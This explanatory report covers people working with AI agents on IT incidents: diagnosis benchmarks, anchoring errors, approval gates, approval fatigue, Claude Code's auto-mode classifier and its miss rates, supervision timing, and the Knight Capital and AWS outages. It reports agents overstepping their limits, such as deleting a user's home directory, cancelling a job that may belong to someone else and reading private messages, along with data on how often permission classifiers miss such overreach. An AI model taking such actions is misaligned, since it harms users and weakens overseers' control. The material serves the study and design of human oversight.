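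Scores drop when the task requires a more detailed answer. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, accepted an answer only if it named the right component and, where the case required them, the fault type and the time of onset. They tested on the most recent fifth of the cases in two public benchmarks, about 120 in all. They also built OpsHarness, an add-on that gives a general-purpose agent diagnostic tools and a store of lessons from past incidents on the same system.

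| Language model | General-purpose agent alone | With OpsHarness, no past lessons | With OpsHarness and past lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 52.8% | 66.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2% | 51.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.8% | 37.8% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3% | 31.6% | 48.4% |

The last two columns are the most relevant to joint work. Lessons about the particular system raised average accuracy from 41.4% to 59.0%, which roughly indicates how much local knowledge helps. Experienced engineers have a lot of this knowledge, and in normal use OpsHarness relies on them to confirm the actual root cause after each incident.

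These scores go out of date quickly. The best reported score on OpenRCA, one of the two benchmarks, was 11.34% when its first version appeared in 2025. On the later cases from the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 in a general-purpose agent reached 44.9%. Huang and colleagues left out very expensive models such as Claude Opus, reasoning that operators could not afford to run them on every incident, so the best available agents may well do better.

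Real incidents can also be harder than benchmarks. The faults in Lu and colleagues' study were injected into a test system. OpenRCA uses failures from real companies, but *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's fault reasons come from a controlled vocabulary. An engineer handling a real incident has no such list, and the reason may be one that nobody has seen before.

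### Time saved and service restored

The Nissist user study is one of the few in which engineers worked with an AI system, and it measured time. Zhao and colleagues, whose literature search ran to August 2026, still call the study unusual. A correct diagnosis doesn't necessarily save time, and even a quick one may not restore the service.

In *Nissist*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 20 engineers to handle the same five incidents, some with the system and some by hand. For each incident, they assigned half the engineers to use the system and half to work by hand.

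| | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in time to mitigate | 98.93% | 94.85% |
| Resolved without human intervention | 77.19% | 52.63% |
| Steps that needed a person | 11.28% | 15.79% |
| Average number of turns | 2.56 | 5.74 |

The reductions are very large but hard to interpret, because An and colleagues give no times in minutes. If an engineer took 20 minutes by hand, a cut of 98.93% would leave about 13 seconds, which is too short for anyone to check a diagnosis. The time saved must come largely from letting the software find and run the documented steps, so the study is better evidence for automating known procedures than for engineers and AI investigating an unknown fault together. It also doesn't report how often the engineers or the system got the cause wrong, or give separate results for new and experienced staff.

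Troubleshooting guides help even without AI, but it is hard to tell how much. Among about 1,000 high-severity incidents at Microsoft, those with a guide took 60% less time to mitigate on average. Huang and colleagues cite a smaller reduction at Microsoft, from an average of about 18 hours to 13 for incidents of the second-highest severity when the right guide was available. Neither comparison is an experiment, and teams write guides for faults they have seen before, which would probably be quicker to fix anyway. *FixItFlow* (2026) observes that some common problems have no guide and that some existing guides are out of date.

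A quick diagnosis can be wrong and delay recovery, as in an incident at a large cloud provider that Huang and colleagues describe. An on-call engineer saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and plausibly blamed the database. Thirty minutes later, another engineer reported that fixing the database had not solved the problem. The actual cause was a container (a packaged program running in isolation) whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. Service returned after a restart. A study that recorded only the time to the first diagnosis would have missed the half-hour delay.

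### When the first explanation is wrong

That engineer settled on a wrong first hypothesis without an agent, but agents can make the problem worse by producing a hypothesis within a minute, in fluent prose, before anyone has formed a view. In the payment incident, suppose the agent first writes "Checkout is overloading the payment service" and attaches a graph of doubled traffic. The engineer wakes the checkout team, who search their recent changes and find one that might explain the traffic, though the link is weak. The agent, now asked about checkout, returns more graphs of checkout. Within twenty minutes, several people and the agent have produced a lot of evidence about the wrong service, and nobody has looked at memory on the payment servers.

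Each step in this sequence is reasonable given the one before. The hypothesis determines what people look for and which colleagues they call, and those colleagues often arrive knowing only the hypothesis. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, adds to the problem, but even without it the team can go wrong because they never see the contrary evidence. Zhao and colleagues warn that an expert may accept a diagnosis because the records it cites look familiar, even when the agent never collected the records that contradict it.

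Agents do make this kind of mistake. Lu and colleagues analysed the 154 failed investigations by one general-purpose agent, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. In 42.0% of the Sonnet failures and 32.7% of the Qwen failures, the agent put too much weight on the most prominent anomaly, which can lead it to blame a service with obvious symptoms instead of the less conspicuous one causing them. More often, in 86.0% and 61.5% of failures respectively, it misread which side of a call the data described, so it could reverse cause and effect between the caller and the service it called. The checkout mistake combines both errors. Lu and colleagues also describe "anchor lock", where the agent keeps its early hypothesis despite later evidence against it.

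Huang and colleagues give an example of a latency spike in a telecom system. The agent attributed the spike to network errors on one host because their counter showed the largest jump, but that counter was always noisy under load. The true cause was an overloaded processor in a container, where the reading had risen less in absolute terms but from almost nothing. An engineer who worked with the system every week would probably have ignored the counter.

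A test suggested by AI can be as misleading as its diagnosis. *TSGuard* (2025) describes a network error in an AI workload for which GPT-4o, now an old model, named hardware failure as the most likely cause and suggested a command to inspect the network device. The on-call engineers traced the error to a configuration variable that mistakenly included an Ethernet device. Inspecting the hardware might have cast doubt on the model's diagnosis, but it would not have pointed to the configuration error.

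The obvious remedy is to keep considering more than one explanation. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a diagnosis record the evidence for and against each candidate, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the others. In the payment incident, that observation is the order in which latency and traffic changed. A third graph of high checkout traffic would not help distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict it. How best to display rival explanations is a question of interface design, but a team can ask "what would we expect to see if this were wrong?" without new software.

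There is some evidence that checks of this kind help agents. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that makes an agent ground its claims in the data and verifies its conclusion. The prototype raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and benchmark. The tests had no human participants, so they can't show whether it would also help engineers reject wrong answers.

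A second agent is a weaker check than it appears, because it may read the same summary and reach the same wrong answer. A wrong answer can also affect later incidents. If the team closes the ticket with "checkout overload" wrongly recorded as the cause, an agent that searches past incidents may cite that ticket next month to support the same mistake.

### When working alone takes less attention

Collaborating with an AI agent also adds work for the engineer. She has to give the agent information it doesn't have access to, read its output, check the important claims and notice when it goes wrong. If she recognizes a fault immediately, this may take longer than fixing it.

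A rough calculation shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let *t* be the time she would need to diagnose the fault alone, *p* the chance that the agent is right, *d* the time a wrong lead wastes, and *b* the time she spends briefing and checking the agent. If she has to start again after a wrong lead, working with the agent saves time on average when

*b* < *pt* − (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose an engineer would need 40 minutes to diagnose a fault alone, and a wrong lead would waste 30 minutes, as it did at the cloud provider. An agent that is right half the time saves her time on average only if briefing it and checking its answer take less than 5 minutes. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 33 minutes. For a familiar fault that she could diagnose alone in 5 minutes, the limit is 90 seconds even with the better agent.

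The formula is crude because it treats *p* and *d* as fixed, when more careful checking should shorten the time lost to a wrong lead. But it shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to when an engineer should use an agent. The agent is most useful on unfamiliar faults that cross several services, where it is often least reliable. Claude Code with the Qwen model found the faulty service in 89.5% of Lu and colleagues' cases when the symptom was two steps from the cause, but in only 57.1% when it was five steps away. The agent that the researchers tested on both models showed no steady decline with Sonnet, so this difficulty may fade as models improve.

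Measuring an investigation in minutes also understates how much attention it demands from the engineer. The three best agents using Qwen needed about 45 to 54 rounds of queries per fault, and Sonnet needed about 31. No engineer can read all of that during an outage. She needs the two or three results on which the diagnosis depends, with links to the original data, and a way to ask for more. If she repeats the whole investigation instead, she duplicates work in the way Bainbridge described.

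The length of an investigation is one useful signal for her. In Lu and colleagues' benchmark, failed investigations ran longer on average than successful ones, by up to 11 rounds among agents that run one query after another. An agent still searching well past its usual number of queries is more likely to be failing than being thorough. At that point the engineer might reasonably take its list of recent changes, tell it to stop, and call the colleague who wrote the cache.

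## Approving actions before they run

When an investigation ends in a proposal, the engineer goes from collaborator to approver. In the payment incident, she has decided to turn off the new cache and restart the servers a few at a time. With human-in-the-loop control, the agent prepares the commands and waits for her approval before running them.

### An approval gate, step by step

The agent first writes out the exact action it proposes. The gate, which is ordinary software, holds the action and shows the engineer a request for approval.

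| What the request shows | In the payment incident | An error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Turn off the new cache, then restart the payment servers four at a time | A batch of 40 instead of 4 |
| Target | 40 production servers, listed by name | A name pattern that also matches the payment database |
| Reason and evidence | Memory has grown since the release, and latency rose before traffic did | A repair for the wrong fault |
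| Expected effect | Memory stays flat, and a tenth of capacity is missing during each restart | Too little capacity left for current traffic |
| Way to undo it | Turn the cache on again; the contents of memory are gone for good | The loss of evidence that a colleague still needs |
| Age of the information | Readings from 20 seconds ago, no deployments since | A change that somebody made in the meantime |

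The engineer can approve, edit or reject the request. Here she edits it so that one server restarts before the other 39. She approves the new version and the agent runs it. The gate then compares memory, latency and failed payments with the expected effect, and the remaining servers restart only if the first one recovers.

An operator's approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent changes an argument afterwards, or a colleague deploys something while the request is waiting, the gate has to require a new approval. If nobody answers, it should block the action and alert someone else.

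A rejection can be ambiguous too. If the engineer rejects a restart of all 40 servers because that is too many at once, the agent may sensibly propose a smaller batch. If she rejects it because a colleague needs the data in memory, the agent should not look for another command that would also clear it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests from coding agents, recommends that tools let people specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

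### Why the command is not enough

An approver who reads only the command can miss what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from coding, where an agent proposes `make clean && make` to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" means. Similarly, in operations, a restart that is harmless on most nights can cause an outage when the standby servers are down for maintenance.

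The approver may also lack a fact from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices.

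Hossain and colleagues tested how much such facts help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
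| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Also the user's instructions and the full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. The last step only reorganized those facts and may have made no difference to unsafe approvals, because the uncertainty range runs from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8. Each version had only 20 users, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. Reorganizing the facts also did not help users catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. Users approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fuller screens.

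People took about twice as long to decide with the fuller screens and found the decisions considerably harder. Twenty extra seconds matters little for one change to a payment service, but the delays add up when a coding agent needs approval a hundred times a day, and requests start to queue.

### Why approving a plan cannot catch a wrong argument

Approving the plan once reduces the number of requests, but it doesn't let the engineer check the actual commands, which the agent writes later using the results of queries it has not yet run. For example, the engineer would be right to approve the plan "Turn off the cache and restart the payment servers in small batches". But if the agent then selects every server whose name begins with "payment", it will include the payment database. The engineer could not have found that mistake in the plan, because the agent had not yet selected the servers.

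Approving a plan is still useful for checking the goal and the method, but catching a wrong argument requires checking the command once it exists. The engineer could do this, or a simple rule could restrict restarts to the 40 listed servers.

Agents have made mistakes of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a stray file named "~". A plan to delete that file would have been correct, but the agent deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as that directory.

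The agent had widened the scope of its task in 50 of the reports. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss. These figures show why the exact arguments matter, but not how often agents go wrong, because people mostly report disasters. Even so, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

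### The Claude Code study

An approver also has to keep reading the requests. People scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them, which is called approval fatigue, and the largest study of it comes from coding. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's coding agent would stop asking users to approve each action and that a language-model classifier would judge the actions instead. Anthropic supported the decision with an experiment.

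A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

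The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
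|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16, or 13.6%. Having a person read every command raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point, from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6% (943 commands) for the two together. With unrelated mistakes, the combined figure would have been 90.5%.

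The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to anyone who sees only their text. But six is a small number, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, one odd command could account for much of the overlap.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's production data seem consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve reflexively.

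That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are bad. An engineer who reads everything and rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. So does an engineer who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random, which on average stops about one bad request. If only 5 of the requests were bad, a perfect approver would approve 99.5%, and a rate of 97% would mean good requests were being rejected. The approval rate should also rise as agents improve, even if people are just as attentive as before.

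The 39% for plans has a similar problem. It shows that users are willing to say no, but a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach or has thought of a new requirement. Few people have such preferences about a command that lists files.

To detect inattention, a team has to know which requests were bad. The experiment used a planted bad request, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regularly testing reviewers with planted errors. They also suggest checking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many.

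Other behaviour points more directly to fatigue. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Of the 107 practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

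People probably overstate how careful they are. But 76.6% of the same group said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so their inattention may be partly selective. It is reasonable to skim a low-risk request, such as reading a log file, to save effort for riskier ones, such as deleting the file.

### How far to trust the study

Anthropic commissioned the experiment, chose the commands and sells the product that performed best. It also leaves out how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked, which is important because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

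The testers had little reason to care what happened to the code, because it wasn't theirs and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. This would make them less careful than an engineer at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than it looks because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The comparison is fair if Anthropic chose the moment of the swap at random, but the company does not say that it did. If it did not, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. A decline is plausible and fits what practitioners say about themselves, but its exact size is not reliable.

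Coding also differs from operations. An on-call engineer knows her service and will have to repair whatever she breaks. She may see only a handful of requests during an incident, which makes the 17% a closer comparison for her than the 5%. But she is tired and in a hurry, and whether an operations command is dangerous often depends on the current state of the system rather than the wording of the command. It isn't clear whether she would do better or worse than the testers.

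Anthropic's second comparison, from May and June 2026, used real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged which sessions contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

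Independent researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiment. The closest study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a preregistered study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these overreaching actions.

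A second group in Yan's study answered only ten requests because a model had already allowed eight safe actions. The ten included all seven excessive requests, and the group approved 46.1% of those. Cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not visibly make people stricter.

| Study | Setting | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding | One per session | 13.6% |
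| Yan, approval of every action | Everyday errands | 39% | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Office tasks | 50% | 45% |

People did much better in the two independent studies. One obvious difference, though not the only one, is that bad requests were common there. Yan counted a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, and 88% of people who approved actions one by one allowed it, perhaps because they didn't mind. Still, if people miss bad requests because such requests are rare, approval gates work worst with the most reliable agents. Bainbridge made a similar observation about operators who watch a machine that almost never fails.

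### Letting a classifier decide

According to Anthropic, file reads, searches and edits to files inside the project run without a check, while its classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands. The classifier makes a quick first pass and reasons at more length only about the actions it flags. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

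The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file. It also removes the evidence needed to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. In the payment incident, the classifier would not receive the query result showing that the name pattern matches the database.

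Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5%. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

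Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the classifier's blocks can be mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the classifier catches about 8 of them and blocks 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. A wrongly blocked coding agent loses little by trying another route, but wrongly blocking a restart during an outage could leave customers unable to make payments for several minutes.

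The same arithmetic casts doubt on a claim by Anthropic. Its *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions included a block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, sessions of about 26 actions would produce that figure even if every action were harmless.

An independent test on work closer to operations gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 DevOps requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, blast radius or level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that the classifier never checks edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Among the 160 actions it did check, it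 missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that their deliberately ambiguous requests are not ordinary traffic, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's. They also ran their test in April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the code it protects. In later tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But an engineer during an outage is likely to type something like "get payments working again", which is closer to Ji's requests than to a clearly dangerous command. The programmer Simon Willison noted that even among clearly dangerous commands, 11% got past the classifier.

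Another approach judges a command by what it does rather than how it reads. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files it changes and which connections it attempts, and gives that record to a model. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state. On tasks where an ordinary-looking tool concealed the harm, 7.8% ended in damage, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The system blocked 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. One of the six existing systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the comparison is weak evidence about Anthropic's own version.

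This suits changes to files and configurations. It can't show how a restart will affect live customer traffic, and restoring a snapshot doesn't recall a payment already sent to a bank. For those effects, the closest equivalent is to try the action on one server first, as the payment engineer did.

### Reviewing production changes

As of November 2026, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand.

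This advice seems to conflict with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes sense if reviewing a production change differs from clicking through a coding session because the reviewer gets few requests, knows the service, sees the real target and effects on screen, and has enough time to check them. The Claude Code study did not test those conditions, but an operations team could do so in its own outage drills, for example by slipping in a restart request whose target list includes the payment database and counting how many engineers stop it.

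## Supervising automation that acts by itself

Once the payment team has approved the same kind of rollback a few dozen times, it may let the agent perform those rollbacks without asking. The on-call engineer then supervises the rollbacks instead of approving each one, and control moves from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop.

### How the arrangement works

Suppose the agent may roll back any payment release less than a day old, four servers at a time. At 3:00 a.m., latency rises above its target. The agent finds that memory use began to grow with the latest release, confirms that a rollback is inside its action envelope, and starts on the first four of 40 servers. It posts a message with the action, the reason and a link to stop the rollback. After each batch, it compares latency and failed payments with the values it predicted and posts the results.

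If failed payments rise, or if the repair needs something outside the envelope, such as a database change, the agent stops and pages the engineer. Most nights pass without an exception like this, and she reads the record in the morning. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that the tool interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode. That is few enough for people to take each interruption seriously, though the figure doesn't show whether the tool interrupted them about the right things.

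The engineer can pause the rollback, which stops further batches and leaves the servers as they are. She can also reverse it by reinstalling the new release, or take over and do the remaining work herself while the agent can only read data. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) also separates interruption from takeover, and notes that designers must decide what happens to an action already in progress. The software might abort at once or finish its current step. If she pauses after four batches, 16 servers run the old release and 24 run the new one, which is a problem if the two versions write payment records differently.

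How much she can prevent depends on when she gets the chance to intervene.

| | Veto window | Live monitoring | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to intervene | During a fixed delay before the action | While the action runs | After the action has finished |
| In the payment incident | "Rolling back in ten minutes unless someone objects" | She watches the batches and pauses after the second | She reads the record at nine |
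| What it can prevent | The whole action | The rest of the action | The same mistake next time |
| Main cost | Payments stall for ten more minutes | Somebody has to watch | The harm has already happened |

The veto window is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the rollback goes ahead if the engineer sleeps through the message.

Some actions happen too fast for a veto window or live monitoring. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. People can review those decisions only afterwards, so only rules set in advance can prevent mistakes.

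### A timing test

The following test is the author's own rule of thumb, not a published standard. Supervision can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

A rollback might restore an old release that can't read the newest payment records, treats those payments as never made, and sends them to the bank a second time. If the bank waits 30 minutes (an illustrative figure) before it moves the money, the company can withdraw the duplicate instructions during that time. An agent trying to free disk space might instead delete the wrong table of payment records. With no backup, the company would have no similar chance to undo the mistake.

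| | Bad rollback | Permanent deletion | Deletion with a seven-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 hours |
| Understand | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decide | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Act | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 8 hours |
| Time until irreversible | 30 minutes | 3 seconds | 7 days |
| Can supervision prevent the harm? | Yes, barely | No | Yes, easily |

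Giving people more time to intervene is often much easier than making them faster. The engineer needs 22 minutes, which leaves her eight to spare on the rollback. If the alert goes to the checkout team first and delays her by 15 minutes, she will be too late to recover the first duplicate payments. She can't undo the permanent deletion, however good her dashboard is, and a ten-minute veto window would be too short for her to prevent it. But if the database keeps deleted tables for a week, she can sleep until morning and still restore the data.

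Many harms build up gradually and have no single deadline. If the bank moved the money immediately, she could not prevent the first duplicate payment, but the left side of the test would still measure how long the duplicates continued. At 50 a minute, there would be 1,100 duplicates in 22 minutes.

How long the operator needs to understand the problem also depends on what she wants to do. She has to know why the old release sends duplicates before she can repair the payment service, but she can pause the rollback as soon as she sees that the duplicates began when the rollback did. A team that expects a diagnosis before anyone stops the automation is unnecessarily adding the slowest step.

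The test should use times from a bad night, because an engineer who is fast enough on average will still be too late fairly often. An agent's skill at long tasks does not increase the time available. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that benchmarks which rate agents by how long their tasks take a human do not measure how long people can safely leave an agent unattended.

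### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty trading software. The software involved no AI agent, but the staff had the same job as any supervisor of fast automation. The most detailed first-hand account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and paid $12 million (SEC, 2013).

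Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 the company began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a flag that switched it on. The function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function, so in 2012 it kept sending orders to exchanges after a customer's order was complete.

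After the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes.

Knight's staff could have noticed the problem much earlier. From 8:01, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old function. Nobody had designed these e-mails as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read such messages. The e-mails began 89 minutes before the market opened, so Knight could have passed the timing test comfortably.

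Senior staff noticed large positions building up when trading began but had more difficulty understanding them. The account mixed positions from several sources. Knight's monitoring tool raised no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volumes were high. The router kept trading while staff looked for the cause.

They then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which left the old function active on those servers too. Rolling back a recent change is the first thing most engineers would try, but it failed here because the old version was the dangerous one.

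Knight could have disconnected the router without first finding the cause. This would not have prevented the whole loss, because every trade after the opening added to it, but disconnecting after five minutes would have avoided most of the 45 minutes of trading. The SEC criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

An automatic limit could have been faster still. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate the router would have passed the limit in about a second, faster than anyone watching a screen could have reacted.

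### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage in the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lasted more than 14 hours. It began in the automation that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DNS translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the fault in detail.

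One program periodically drew up a plan of which addresses DynamoDB's name should lead to. Three copies of a second program applied the plans independently, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. On the night of 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a newer plan was in use there, and the slow copy overwrote it. Another copy, which had just finished applying the newest plan, was deleting outdated ones, and it deleted the old plan that had just come into use.

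DynamoDB's domain name no longer resolved to any address. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped every copy of the automation from applying further plans, so the automation could not fix the error.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The DNS record becomes empty, and engineers start to investigate |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restore important internal tools |
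| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of the system that manages AWS's physical servers |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for the load balancers |
| 2:20 p.m. | The event ends |

In an earlier statement, Amazon gave 12:26 as the time of the DNS diagnosis, so engineers took either 38 or 50 minutes to understand the fault. Customers lost access as soon as the record became empty, and no supervisor could have prevented that. The repair came an hour and three-quarters after the later diagnosis time, partly because the outage had disabled tools the engineers needed.

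The outage continued after AWS restored DNS. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the night. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, the attempts timed out and queued up again faster than it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers cautiously tried several remedies before one worked. Another backlog then delayed network settings for new machines by hours.

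That delay caused a second automatic system to fail health checks on healthy load balancers because their new machines had no network settings yet. The system took load balancer nodes out of service, put them back when the next check succeeded, and eventually redirected traffic away from whole data-centre zones, which removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers fixed the connection errors by turning off this automatic failover 2 hours and 44 minutes after monitoring detected the problem.

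This second failure is closer to a supervisor's normal work than the DNS fault, because people could still reverse the harm the automation was causing and had a working switch. AWS gives no reason for the delay, but removing a machine that fails its health check is usually correct, so the removals may not have looked like a fault.

AWS has since turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it can fix the error. It is also limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove during failover, which would give engineers more time before a similar mistake becomes serious.

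### How often automation needs a person

The Knight and AWS incidents are famous because they went so badly. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) covers a broader set of incidents, drawn from the VOID, a collection of public software incident reports that Nash leads. She searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing", which returned 459 reports. After reading and coding them, she kept 189 in which automation played a part. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of those incidents.

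Nash's three-in-four figure applies to incidents serious enough to write up, so it is not an overall failure rate for automation. The sample leaves out most of automation's successes, because companies rarely publish a report about a server that restarted itself before anyone noticed. In the incidents that were written up, automation often contributed to the fault or got in the way of the repair, and a team that plans for supervisors to do nothing will be unprepared for most of them.

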